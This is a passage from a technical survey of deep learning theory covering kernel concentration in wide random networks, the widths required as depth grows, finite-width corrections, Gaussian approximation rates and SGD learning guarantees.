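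The ReLU requires a larger α. The 2016 paper obtains it from standard inequalities for variables with exponential tails and does not specify its value. The squared output of a normalised ReLU neuron has variance 5, so α² must be at least 5 for averages of many such terms to satisfy the concentration condition.

### The widths in numbers

The table applies the general formula to fully connected networks, for an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent. The columns for β = 2 use α = 1, the limiting case for bounded activations. The last column is in units of α², which is at least 5 for the ReLU.

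| Hidden layers L | B_L for β = 2 | Width for β = 2, α = 1 | B_L for β = 1 | Width for β = 1, divided by α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,340 | 1 | 1,340 |
| 2 | 3 | 13,300 | 2 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 7 | 76,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 1.6 million | 5 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.9 billion | 10 | 180,000 |

Moving from depth two to depth three multiplies the required width by about 10 in the bounded case and by about 4.4 when β = 1. At ten hidden layers, the two widths differ by a factor of 10,000, and the ReLU's larger α offsets very little of that difference.

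Even the better figure requires about 900,000 neurons in each of ten ReLU layers when α² = 5, which means some 800 billion weights between two neighbouring layers. For the bounded case, Martens and colleagues say the required width would be prohibitive on real hardware for even a moderately deep network. In 2021 they knew of no other work that bounded the kernel error of a whole network in this way. The theorem shows that a sufficient width exists and how it scales, but the figures don't help in choosing the width of an actual network.

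### One pair of inputs at a time

The guarantee applies to any single pair x, x′ chosen before the weights are drawn. For each pair, it can fail on a small fraction of draws. These draws can differ from pair to pair, so the theorem does not rule out that most draws fail for at least one pair.

The union bound extends the guarantee to all pairs from a finite set of inputs, as it does at depth two. With ten thousand inputs, ten layers and β = 1, the required width rises from 180,000α² to about 530,000α². The 2016 proof has no covering argument for a whole region. Daniely and colleagues do not need one to pass from kernel values to functions, because a finite sample of inputs is enough.

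### Other ways to initialise the network

Daniely and colleagues state that their theorems extend to networks with random biases, which make the induction slightly more favourable. If biases contribute a share s of the variance of each neuron's total input, errors from the layer below are multiplied by 1 − s, so (1 − s)β replaces β in the sum. For the ReLU with s = 0.1, the sum can never exceed about 10, however many layers there are. With 100 hidden layers and the usual accuracy, the width falls from about 23 million to about 226,000, both in units of α². But biases also push the kernel values of different inputs towards 1, so an error of 0.1 may be large compared with the differences that remain.

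The layers can also differ in width, an extension the 2016 paper describes as straightforward. Early layers should be wider because their errors can grow in every layer that follows. In the bounded case with β = 2 and ten layers, the widths that minimise the total number of neurons range from about 3.4 billion in the first layer to about 53 million in the last. This only halves the total, from 19 billion with equal widths to 9 billion.

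The analysis is harder for orthogonal initialisation, where the weight matrix is a suitably scaled random rotation instead of a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The weights of different neurons in a layer then depend on each other, so the first step of the induction no longer makes the neurons independent. According to *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, James Martens proved a similar bound for orthogonal weights in 2021, but only for L = 1 (depth two), and conjectured that it extends to more layers.

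### Slack in the argument

The induction adds up the errors of all the layers as if they pointed in the same direction. With β = 1, ten errors of size t then add up to 10t. Independent random errors with mean zero would partly cancel and typically add up to about √10·t, or 3.2t. If the errors do cancel this way, the width needs to grow only in proportion to L instead of L². *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* cites a 2020 lemma by Sam Buchanan, Dar Gilboa and John Wright that gives a width linear in L for ReLU networks, though with a worse dependence on δ.

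For bounded activations, the bound may be loose mainly because β allows for the worst possible combination of errors in a, b and c at every layer. Daniely and colleagues conjectured that many other activations behave as well as the ReLU, but left open whether the exponential factor could be made polynomial. Martens and colleagues likewise expected a better bound under more carefully chosen assumptions, but allowed that the exponential growth could be real for some activations.

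## How large the error is at finite width

The layer-by-layer theorem gives a sufficient width, which may be far more than a network needs. For the ReLU, an exact calculation gives part of the necessary width, and the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width. Other activations can do much better or worse.

### The squared length in a ReLU network

In a fully connected network of width r with the normalised ReLU, the empirical kernel of an input x with itself at hidden layer l, written aₗ, is the scaled squared length of that layer's outputs. If x has length 1, aₗ equals 1 in every layer at infinite width.

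Given the layers below, each neuron in layer l receives a sum √aₗ₋₁·g, where g is standard normal. Its squared output is aₗ₋₁ times 2·max(0, g)², a variable with mean 1 and mean square 6, and so with variance 5. Averaging over the r neurons gives

aₗ = aₗ₋₁·Fₗ,

where Fₗ has mean 1 and variance 5/r. The distribution of Fₗ is the same whatever the layers below look like, so the factors are independent. After L layers the squared length has mean exactly 1 and mean square

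(1 + 5/r)ᴸ, or about exp(5L/r).

The kurtosis that Grzejdziak computed is three times this number. At width 100, the mean square is 1.63 for ten hidden layers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.79. For 100 layers, the mean square is about 131.

Rare draws account for most of that 131. The logarithm of a_L is a sum of L independent terms, so it is roughly normal, with mean −2.5L/r and variance 5L/r. With 100 layers of width 100, the median of a_L is about 0.08. Nica and Ortmann (2026) recall an earlier result in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*: the variance of a neuron becomes log-normal when depth and width go to infinity in a fixed ratio.

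For a standard deviation of ε, the width must be about 5L/ε². This calculation is exact, so a better proof cannot lower the requirement. With the usual accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the normal approximation gives about 33,000 neurons per layer for ten hidden layers and 330,000 for 100. The 2016 bound, which grows like L², requires at least 900,000 and 113 million for the same depths. The width must therefore grow at least linearly with depth, and for the lengths linear growth is enough. The same is plausible for the correlation between two inputs, since the ReLU's dual activation does not enlarge errors in the correlation and the new errors in each layer partly cancel.

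If the layers have different widths r₁, …, r_L, the mean square is the product of the factors 1 + 5/rₗ. For wide layers, only the sum of the reciprocals 1/rₗ matters. A single layer of width 10 contributes a factor of 1.5, nearly as much as ten layers of width 100 together.

Some of the error in length is harmless to a learner. If a random draw multiplies the outputs for every input by the same number, the trained output weights can undo it, though their norm changes. The errors in length are strongly correlated for similar inputs. But for inputs at right angles, the errors from the first layer are independent, so no common rescaling can remove them.

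### The neural tangent kernel of deep networks

The NTK adds up contributions from every layer, and each contribution involves gradients as well as outputs. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied its value K(x, x) for a single input in a randomly initialised ReLU network. They found that the mean square of K(x, x), divided by its squared mean, is of order

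exp(5 × depth/width),

up to constant factors that do not depend on the size of the network. For unequal widths, the sum of the reciprocal widths again replaces the ratio. The weights need not be Gaussian. It is enough that their distribution is symmetric, has a density and has a finite fourth moment.

If depth and width go to infinity together, the NTK does not converge to a fixed kernel. Because the formula's constants are unspecified, it is of little use for networks whose depth is a small fraction of their width, which is the usual case in practice.

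Hanin and Nica's exact formula for the mean of K(x, x) depends on the depth and the input but not on the widths. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, proved by another method that the mean has no finite-width correction for any activation, such as the ReLU, whose output is only rescaled when the input is rescaled. This is consistent with the exponential above, which describes the spread around the mean.

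Hanin and Nica also calculated how far the NTK moves in the first step of SGD on one example with the squared loss. Per unit of learning rate, the average change relative to the mean kernel is of order

depth²/(width × input dimension) × exp(5 × depth/width).

With width 1,000 and 100 input coordinates, the relative change in the kernel is about 0.001 at depth 10 and 0.16 at depth 100, up to constant factors. At a fixed depth the change shrinks to zero as the width grows, but in a deep network the kernel can start to adapt to the data. They conjecture that there is a useful middle range, where the ratio of depth to width is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to change.

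### Layers that get wider with depth

One can also keep the NTK under control by making later layers wider. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, proved a concentration bound for fully connected networks in which hidden layer k has k²m neurons. Their activations have the form as + b|s|, which includes the ReLU (a = b) and the absolute value (a = 0). Let l be the depth and n the number of inputs, none of them parallel to another and none longer than 1. For a network with one output, the NTK matrix of these inputs, divided by n, differs from its infinite-width limit by at most a constant times

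[Δ⁻² + (1 + ln l)·l]·κ²·√(ln(ln)·ln m)/√m, where ln(ln) means the logarithm of l times n,

with probability at least 1 − O(1/m). Here Δ = b²/(a² + b²) and κ = (|a| + |b|)/√(a² + b²).

The error grows about linearly with depth, but so does the NTK, because it is a sum over layers, so the relative error is of order 1/√m, apart from logarithms. The error also depends only logarithmically on the number of inputs. For comparison, a 2024 bound by Xu and Zhu, which covers all inputs on the unit sphere at once, requires a width that grows like exp((l − 1)²).

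κ² is 2 for the ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. In a deep network, the ReLU's bound is about twice as large as the absolute value's, and a ReLU network needs four times the width to match the smaller bound.

Much of the proof deals with the gradients. The backward pass depends on the forward pass because both use the same weights, but the standard calculation of the infinite-width NTK treats them as independent. Terjék and González-Sánchez show that the resulting error is of order 1/m.

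They argue that quadratic growth in width is also necessary. Let D be the distance between the two hidden vectors after rescaling both to length 1. In an infinitely wide ReLU network, D at layer k shrinks roughly like 1/k, so 1/D grows by a nearly constant amount per layer. At finite width, each layer changes D by a random fraction of order one over the square root of the layer's width. This changes 1/D by about k divided by that square root, which stays constant only if the width grows like k². In 32-layer networks with the absolute value as activation, they compared 1/D with its infinite-width limit for 1,000 random pairs of handwritten digits. When layer k had width k²m, the error was of the same order in every layer. The error grew linearly with k for widths km, and quadratically for equal widths.

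However, this standard is strict, because it fixes the absolute error of a quantity that grows with depth. If a fixed percentage error in D is acceptable, the same estimate suggests that equal widths of order L are enough. The quadratic pattern also requires many neurons. With m = 100 and 31 hidden layers, the last hidden layer has 96,100 neurons and the whole network has about a million.

Measuring D has an advantage over measuring the kernel value. After 100 ReLU layers, even inputs that started at right angles have an infinite-width correlation within about 0.004 of 1, so a guarantee that the kernel is accurate to 0.1 is of little use in telling them apart.

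### Ordered, critical and chaotic networks

How errors and differences travel through many layers depends largely on the slope of the dual activation at correlation 1. For a normalised activation,

σ̂′(1) = expected value of σ′(X)²,

where X is standard normal. If two inputs have correlation 1 − u, with u very small, then their correlation one layer later is about 1 − σ̂′(1)·u. Biases with a share s of the variance multiply the slope by 1 − s.

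Poole and colleagues distinguished three regimes in 2016. In an ordered network the slope is below 1 and nearby inputs become more alike with each layer, while in a chaotic network it is above 1 and they move apart. A network with a slope of exactly 1 is critical. This boundary is usually called the "edge of chaos", the EOC in the title of Terjék and González-Sánchez's paper. The mean squared gradient is also multiplied by the slope from one layer to the next, so over many layers gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones.

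| Normalised activation | Slope at correlation 1 | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases with a 10 per cent share | 0.9 | Ordered |
| ReLU | 1 | Critical |
| Exponential | 1 | Critical |
| tanh | 1.18 | Chaotic |
| Quadratic, (z² − 1)/√2 | 2 | Chaotic |

Any nonlinear activation with mean zero is chaotic without biases. The coefficients of its dual, a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + …, sum to 1, so the dual's slope at ρ = 1, which is a₁² + 2a₂² + …, must exceed 1. For tanh, biases that contribute about 15 per cent of the variance bring the slope back to the critical value of 1.

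Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found that when depth and width go to infinity together, the variability of the NTK grows exponentially with depth in critical and chaotic networks, but not in ordered ones. Only in the ordered regime can the NTK of a deep network stay constant during training. Whether kernel theory describes a network therefore depends on the initialisation as well as on the ratio of depth to width.

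### Whether the exponential width is real

For smooth bounded activations, the 2016 theorem requires a width that grows exponentially with depth, and Daniely and colleagues left open whether polynomial width would suffice. Two calculations show that the answer depends on the activation.

Normalised tanh needs far fewer neurons per layer than the theorem requires. An error in the squared length is multiplied by about 0.46 at each layer, because tanh flattens out for large inputs. For two inputs at right angles, the correct kernel value is 0 in every layer, and the slope of the dual activation there is 0.93. Each layer therefore passes on 93 per cent of the error it receives and adds a new random error of typical size 1/√r, where r is the layer's width. The total levels off at about 2.7/√r. With the usual accuracy and failure probability, roughly 5,000 neurons per layer are enough at any depth,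 whereas the theorem requires about 90 quadrillion for ten layers.

Nearly identical inputs are the difficult case, because tanh is chaotic and the distance between them grows from layer to layer. But the random error in each layer is proportional to their distance at that layer, so it also starts out tiny. This is a first-order analysis of small errors, not a proof, but it supports the conjecture of Daniely and colleagues that many activations behave as well as the ReLU. It does not contradict Seleznova's result for chaotic networks, which concerns the NTK and hence the gradients.

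For other activations the exponential growth is real. Take

σ(z) = c·(cos(z/2) − e^(−1/8)),

with c ≈ 6.4 chosen to make the mean square 1. This function and all its derivatives are bounded, so the theorem covers it. Suppose that the squared length in one layer is 1 + e, for a small error e. Using the expected values of cosines of normal variables, one finds that the expected squared length in the next layer is about 1 + 1.76e. The exact factor is 2s/(eˢ − 1) with s = 1/4.

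An error made in the first layer is therefore about 160 times as large by the tenth. The first layer's error is of order 1/√r, so each additional layer multiplies the width needed for a given accuracy by 1.76², or about 3.1. At any fixed width, a deep enough network ends up with a squared length near 0.37 or near 52, depending on the random weights, and almost never near 1.

So no proof can replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one for all smooth bounded activations. The theorem's own factor for this activation is much larger than 3.1. The bad cases depend on whether an error in length grows or shrinks, so a condition on how the activation treats lengths might still exclude them. The slope at correlation 1 does not identify them, because tanh and this cosine are both chaotic.

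### How close the outputs are to Gaussian

Many papers measure how close the distribution of a random network's outputs is to that of the limiting Gaussian process, rather than the error in the kernel. If the hidden layers are fixed and the output weights are Gaussian, the outputs for a few inputs are exactly Gaussian, and their covariances are the values of the empirical kernel. These covariances vary across draws of the hidden layers, so the overall distribution of the outputs is a mixture of Gaussians.

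Nica and Ortmann expand this mixture around the Gaussian with the average covariance. The kernel's fluctuations average to zero, so their first-order effect cancels and the leading correction comes from their variance. The fluctuations are of order 1/√r, so their variance is of order 1/r, and the output distribution is within order 1/r of a Gaussian.

For a ReLU network and one input, the fourth cumulant of the output (its fourth moment minus the value 3 that a standard normal variable would have) is exactly

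3·[(1 + 5/r)ᴸ − 1],

which is three times the variance of the squared length a_L. When L/r is small, the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, comes to about 0.88·L/r. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons this is 0.009, while the kernel value k_w(x, x) is typically off by 0.22. With 10,000 neurons the two figures are 0.00009 and 0.022.

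When only the output layer is trained, the result depends on the kernel of one particular draw of the random weights. An output distribution that is within 0.009 of normal when averaged over all draws is not evidence that this kernel is accurate.

Some results for outputs use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein-1 uses the average distance moved, and Wasserstein-2 uses the root mean square, which is stricter. Basteri and Trevisan proved a rate of 1/√r in Wasserstein-2 for networks of any depth. Trevisan improved the rate to 1/r when the limiting covariance matrix of the chosen inputs is invertible. Celli and Peccati proved the same rate in total variation and showed that it is optimal. Favaro and colleagues used the convex distance, which compares probabilities only on convex sets. They also compared the network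 with its limit as whole random functions and obtained a rate of r^(−1/8).

These results assume Gaussian weights. With other weights, the outputs are no longer exactly Gaussian when the hidden layers are fixed, and a proof has to bound that difference at every layer. Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, did so with almost no conditions on the limiting covariance, but their bound decays as a power of the width r with an exponent of only about (1/6)ᴸ for L hidden layers. With two hidden layers, the bound falls like r^(−1/36), so halving it requires a network about 69 billion times as wide. They attribute the slow rate to a smoothing step that the proof repeats at every layer, and presume that the best possible rate is nearer 1/√r.

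Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the rate from worsening with depth by replacing the weights with Gaussian ones one layer at a time. The first layer has to be Gaussian from the start. Their theorem gives a rate of r^(−1/8) in Wasserstein-2, although their introduction gives roughly r^(−1/4). With Gaussian biases, they obtain 1/√r in total variation and Wasserstein-1.

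| Result | Hidden weights | Distance | Rate in the width r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian | Wasserstein-2 | r^(−1/2) |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Convex | r^(−1/2) |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian | Total variation, Wasserstein-2 | r^(−1) |
| Nica and Ortmann, with a correction term | Gaussian | Total variation | r^(−2) |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | General | Wasserstein-1 | about r^(−(1/6)ᴸ) |
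| Giovagnini and colleagues | General after the first layer | Wasserstein-2 | r^(−1/8) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues, Gaussian biases | General after the first layer | Total variation, Wasserstein-1 | r^(−1/2) |

In every bound except Balasubramanian and Ross's, the exponent does not depend on depth once the network has more than one hidden layer. Depth affects the constant instead. The ReLU calculation shows that the constant must grow at least in proportion to L for this activation.

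The constant also depends on the number of inputs, n. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examined this dependence in Basteri and Trevisan's bound for networks with one hidden layer. For polynomial activations, the constant grows at most like √n, so the bound on the total error is of order √(n/r) and is informative only if the width r exceeds n. The bound on the error per input does not grow with n. From this they derived a rate of 1/√r for the largest error over a compact region, again for one hidden layer and polynomial activations.

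### Corrections in powers of one over the width

One can calculate the leading difference between a finite network and its infinite-width limit and add it to the limit, instead of bounding the distance between them. Sho Yaida derived such a correction layer by layer for deep networks in 2020, and Boris Hanin later made the approach rigorous. Hanin proved that in a network of width r, the 2k-th cumulant of the neurons in a layer is of order r^(1−k), so each further power of 1/r involves only finitely many new quantities.

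Nica and Ortmann write the first correction as an explicit density, a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial of degree four. Including this correction reduces the error from order 1/r to order 1/r². They also give formulas for computing it layer by layer, for several inputs and general activations. In a deep network, the expansion is in powers of L/r. When that ratio is near 1, all the terms are of similar size, so a fixed number of them no longer describes the network.

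Guillen and colleagues computed the first correction to the average of both kernels, using diagrams from particle physics to organise the algebra. They tested it on the fourth layer of a network with the GELU activation, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They averaged the conjugate kernel over a million random networks and the NTK over 100,000, and the corrected values agreed with these averages at widths of about 20 and above.

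Twenty neurons is far fewer than the thousands or millions in the concentration bounds. But the corrected formula predicts the average kernel over many networks, and a single network of width 20 can still have a kernel far from that average.

### The average error of a trained output layer

Even the average performance of a trained output layer depends on more than the average kernel. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, analyses ridge regression on the outputs of a fixed random network and averages the result over draws of the hidden weights. With N training examples, targets y and empirical kernel matrix K, the training error is

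(γ²/N)·yᵀ(K + γI)⁻²y,

where γ is the strength of the penalty on the kernel's scale. This is not linear in K, so its average is not its value at the average kernel.

The effect is visible even with a single training example. If its target is 1, the error is γ²/(k + γ)², where k is the kernel value of the example with itself. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, k has mean 1 and variance 0.05. For γ = 0.1, the average kernel gives an error of 0.0083. Because the error is a convex function of k, the variance of k raises the mean error by about 0.0010, or 12 per cent. The error from a single draw typically differs from 0.0083 by more than that, about 0.0034.

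In general, for a fixed training set, depth and γ, the correction to the average training error is of order 1/r, and Kim bounds the remainder by order r^(−3/2). The average test error has a similar correction, but it also depends on how kernel errors among training inputs vary together with kernel errors between training and test inputs. Kim proves that no statistic of the training kernel alone can determine this joint variation in every case. In experiments, leaving out the terms for this joint variation did not affect the predicted training error but made the predicted test error wrong. These terms were sometimes larger than the total correction because other terms nearly cancelled them.

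The accuracy of the corrected formula depends on the size of the kernel's error after multiplication by (G + γI)⁻¹, where G is the average kernel matrix, and not on width alone. In a direction where G has an eigenvalue of 0.001, and with γ also equal to 0.001, this multiplies the error by 500. A kernel error of 0.01 then becomes 5, which is far too large for the expansion, although the same error would be negligible with γ = 1.

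## From close kernels to guarantees for gradient descent

The layer-by-layer theorem bounds the error in individual kernel values. A learning guarantee also requires a result about functions, and then one about the functions that training finds. Daniely and colleagues proved the result about functions in 2016, which is enough when only the last layer is trained. A year later, Daniely extended it to SGD on every layer.

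### Swapping the kernel inside a function

Let f be a target of norm at most M in the conjugate kernel's space. At depth two, about (M/ε)² neurons are enough, because f is an average of independent random features. In a deeper network, the mean kernel of the last layer's neurons depends on the draw of the layers below, and f may not even belong to that kernel's space. Daniely and colleagues therefore use an argument that works for any two kernels with similar values:

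- Draw a finite sample of inputs from the data distribution, independently of the weights.
- Approximate f on the sample by a sum c₁k(x₁, x) + … + c_N·k(x_N, x), whose centres are sample points and whose coefficients have a small total size.
- Replace k by the empirical kernel k_w and keep the coefficients. As at depth two, some choice of output weights produces the new function.
- Bound how much the replacement changes the function's values and its norm.

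Large coefficients would magnify every error in the kernel. The proof uses a hypothetical run of SGD on the sample to show that a sum with small coefficients exists. The run starts from the zero function and takes steps of size ε, with the absolute error as the loss. Each step adds one kernel function with coefficient ε or −ε. By a standard result, (M/ε)² steps bring the average error down to ε. The absolute values of the coefficients then add up to at most (M/ε)²·ε = M²/ε. For M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means at most 10,000 steps and a total of at most 1,000.

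If every kernel value on the sample is accurate to within τ, the replacement changes the function by at most τM²/ε at each sample point. This bound equals ε when τ = (ε/M)². For this τ, the squared norm changes by at most τ(M²/ε)² = M², so the new norm is at most √2·M.

The width needed for a kernel accuracy of τ grows like 1/τ², which gives the factor M⁴/ε⁴ in the theorem. In the example, τ is 0.0001 and the factor is 100 million. The proof adds up four errors of size ε, so keeping the total to ε multiplies the required width by another 256. With these constants, the theorem requires more than a trillion neurons even for a depth-two network with products between −1 and 1, whereas the direct argument requires 10,000 for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. As in the kernel theorem, the required width grows exponentially with depth for bounded activations and quadratically for the ReLU. Daniely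 and colleagues call the polynomial growth "rather large" and leave open whether it can be improved.

Conversely, the theorem shows that if the network can produce a function with output weights of moderate size, the conjugate kernel's space contains a function of norm at most √2·M whose loss is no more than slightly larger. A wide random network with a trained last layer therefore cannot do much better than its kernel unless the output weights are large.

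### Why a finite sample is enough

The swap controls the function only at the sample points, but the theorem is about the expected loss over all inputs. A result of Bartlett and Mendelson implies that if k(x, x) is bounded, a sample of order (M/ε)² is large enough for the average loss on the sample to be within ε of the expected loss, simultaneously for all functions of norm at most M. This holds in both kernel spaces, so two such functions that nearly agree on the sample also have nearly the same expected loss. The sample size does not depend on the input dimension, and a union bound over pairs of sample points increases the required width only logarithmically in the sample size.

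With the ReLU, the empirical kernel k_w(x, x) has no fixed upper bound. The 2016 theorem for the ReLU therefore contains the logarithm of the number of possible examples. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 8 bits per colour, this logarithm is about 17,000.

Daniely removed this factor in 2017. His version allows the kernel to be inaccurate on a small fraction of inputs and bounds the error they contribute. The bound on the network's output at those inputs grows exponentially with depth, so the fraction has to be exponentially small. The width depends only on the logarithm of the fraction, so this adds just one factor of L, and the width grows like L³ instead of L².

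Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so SGD on that layer, starting from zero, comes within a small multiple of ε of the best function of norm M in polynomially many steps.

### Training every layer

When gradient descent also trains the lower layers, the features change and the problem is no longer convex. In 2017 Daniely knew of only one earlier guarantee for gradient training in this setting, *Learning Polynomials with Neural Networks* by Andoni, Panigrahy, Valiant and Zhang (2014). By his account, it covers regression with fully connected networks of depth two, where the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly distributed and the target is a polynomial of constant degree. The algorithm is full gradient descent, which in effect uses an infinitely large batch at every step.

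Daniely's theorem holds for any input distribution, any batch size, any convex loss that changes no faster than the prediction, and any computation skeleton with ReLU or smooth bounded activations. The output weights start at zero and all other weights start at random values. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, with high probability over the initial weights, SGD reaches a step at which its expected loss is within ε of that of the best function with norm at most M in the conjugate kernel's space. The theorem does not identify that step, which need not be the last one.

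The proof starts from the swap argument. At initialisation there is a set of output weights W* with nearly the loss of the best kernel function, and its length is only of order M/√r. SGD doesn't know W*, but a standard inequality from online learning compares the two:

average loss of SGD ≤ average loss of W* + ‖W*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps, and G a bound on the length of the gradient with respect to the output weights.

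This inequality holds even if the convex problem changes from step to step. The last layer's problem changes slightly as the lower layers move, so the proof only has to show that the same W* remains good throughout.

It does so by bounding how far the lower layers can move. Write the learning rate as η′/r, and let A be a constant that depends on the architecture but not on the width. Then:

- The gradient with respect to the lower weights has length at most A√r. After t steps, these weights have moved a distance of at most tη′A/√r.
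- Moving the lower weights by one unit changes the list of outputs of the last hidden layer by at most A√r. The list therefore changes by at most tη′A², however wide the network is.
- Since W* has length of order M/√r, the prediction it gives changes by an amount of order Mtη′A²/√r.

The last quantity vanishes as the width grows, because the vector of outputs has length about √r and a bounded change becomes small relative to it.

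Keeping the change below ε for all T steps gives the width. With the smallest T that the theorem allows, which makes Tη′ of order M²/ε, the width is of order

M⁶A⁴/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor.

For a fully connected ReLU network whose inputs are d signs, the theorem's constant gives A⁴ = 4096ᴸ·(d + 1)²/4. With d = 100, M = 10, ε = 0.1 and one hidden layer, the bound on the width is about 10¹⁷ neurons, even without the unspecified constant and the logarithm. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the bound by 4,096. If L = log₂ d, then 4096ᴸ is d¹², so the bound is still polynomial in the dimension, with a total exponent of 14.

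Starting with random output weights, as people usually do, is harder to analyse. The weight vector for each output has length about 1, far more than the M/√r of W*, so the online argument no longer works. Daniely instead shows that the gradient remains large as long as the classifier makes too many errors, so the loss keeps falling. This version covers only classification with the logistic loss, smooth bounded activations and data that the kernel can separate with a margin. It guarantees success with probability only 1/4.

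In both versions, the proof treats the movement of the lower layers as a disturbance and has to keep it small. The theorem shows that training the lower layers does no harm compared with the kernel, but it doesn't show that training them helps.

### What SGD is guaranteed to learn

The main application is to polynomials. Daniely considers fully connected networks with random biases and any depth from two to log d, where the input is either d signs or a unit vector in d dimensions. SGD on these networks learns every constant-degree polynomial with polynomially bounded coefficients, and does so in polynomial time. The biases matter because they supply the powers of x·x′ missing from the ReLU's dual activation.

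It follows that SGD can learn several classes of logical formula, including conjunctions ("these five features are all present") and formulas in disjunctive or conjunctive normal form with either a constant number of terms or a constant number of literals in each term. Daniely notes that these make up a considerable fraction of the classes known to be learnable in polynomial time. Exceptions include decision lists and parities. SGD can also learn any continuous function on the sphere, though the width and the number of steps need not be polynomial.

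Similar results hold for convolutional networks with a constant number of convolutional layers. The theorem assumes new examples at every step. If training instead reuses a fixed set, the guarantee applies to the training loss and extends to new data only if the set is large enough.

Daniely compared capacities to measure how much remained unexplained. The capacity of a class of learning problems is the smallest number of examples with which some algorithm can bring the error below 10 per cent with at least 90 per cent probability. For a depth-two ReLU network with r hidden neurons, the problems his theorem guarantees SGD will solve have a capacity of order r^(1/3), while everything the network can express has a capacity of order r². With a million neurons, these capacities are about 100 and a trillion, ignoring constants.

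The exponent of 1/3 matches the width bound, which grows like M⁶. Functions of norm M take about M² examples to learn, so with r neurons, M² can be about r^(1/3). Daniely challenged readers to prove that SGD on such a network learns at least one class whose capacity grows faster than r.

Because of the hardness results, he did not expect to close the gap by analysing everything the network can express. He looked for guarantees in classes that were linear in some fixed set of features, or contained in such a class, because all but a few of the classes known to be efficiently learnable were of this kind.

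### Zero training error with the tangent kernel

A series of papers from 2018 and 2019 used the neural tangent kernel to prove a different guarantee, that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly.

Let u be the list of the network's predictions on the n training inputs, y the list of labels, and K the NTK matrix of these inputs. With the squared loss and very small steps, u changes at the rate −K(u − y). If K were constant, the component of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ would shrink like e^(−μt), where t is the training time. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, would set the slowest rate, so the whole error would decay exponentially if λ were positive. In a wide network, each weight moves very little during training, so K stays close to its initial value and the argument holds approximately. This regime is often called lazy training.

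Simon Du and colleagues proved such a theorem for depth two in 2018. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the required width in these early analyses as n⁶/λ⁴, up to constants, which is 10²² neurons for 1,000 examples and λ = 0.1. Another paper by Du and colleagues extended the method to deep networks. It bounds the change in each layer by a multiple of the change in the layer below, so the required width of a plain fully connected network grows exponentially with depth. Residual connections avoid this exponential growth. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song obtained a width polynomial in both the depth and the number of examples for fully connected ReLU networks. They showed that the loss is almost convex, in a suitable sense, near the initial weights.

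Fitting the training data does not by itself imply good predictions on new data. For depth two, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues bounded the error on new data by a quantity of order

√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n),

where K is now the infinite-width NTK matrix. The number yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest function in the NTK's space that fits all the labels. So the norm again decides what the network learns. Random labels typically require a function with a squared norm of order n, which makes the bound useless, while simple labels may require a much smaller one.

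For a fixed dataset, the assumption that λ is positive is weaker than it looks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) cites a proof that λ is positive for training inputs in general position if the activation is not a polynomial. But as Li and colleagues point out, λ tends to zero as the dataset grows, so a width of order n⁶/λ⁴ grows faster than n⁶.

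### The sharpest widths, again at depth two

By 2019, the best results for fitting n random examples still required about n² weights. Daniely (2019) reduced this to about n, up to logarithmic factors, in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*. The examples are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions with random labels of +1 or −1, and n = d^c for some c > 1. SGD on a depth-two network with about n/d hidden neurons classifies any desired fraction of them correctly. Each neuron has d input weights, so the network has about n weights in total, and no network with far fewer could fit even slightly more than half of the labels. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million points in 1,000 dimensions need about 1,000 neurons, compared with a billion if n² weights were required.

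The network starts in an unusual way. The hidden neurons come in pairs with identical random input weights, and their output weights are B and −B, so the initial output is exactly zero. When B is very large, tiny changes in the hidden weights are enough to fit the data. SGD then behaves almost exactly like linear learning on the gradient features

σ′(w·x)·x,

where w is the list of a neuron's initial input weights.

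Each such feature is a list of d numbers, and the question is whether it helps approximate a target as much as d separate random features would. Let f be a target of norm M in the space of the corresponding kernel. As with ordinary random features, f is an average over random neurons, but the weight on each neuron is a vector v(w) instead of a number. A neuron contributes σ′(w·x)·(v(w)·x). In the worst case x points in the same direction as v(w), and the root-mean-square error with q neurons is of order M/√q.

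If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the mean square of v(w)·x is about 1/d of the squared length of v(w). The variance therefore falls by a factor of d, the error is of order M/√(qd), and each neuron counts as d features. The function that fits n random labels has a squared norm of order n, so about n/d neurons are enough for a constant error. Fitting every point this way would require an error below 1/n, and so about n³ weights. Daniely needed a more refined analysis of the random points to reduce the number of weights to n.

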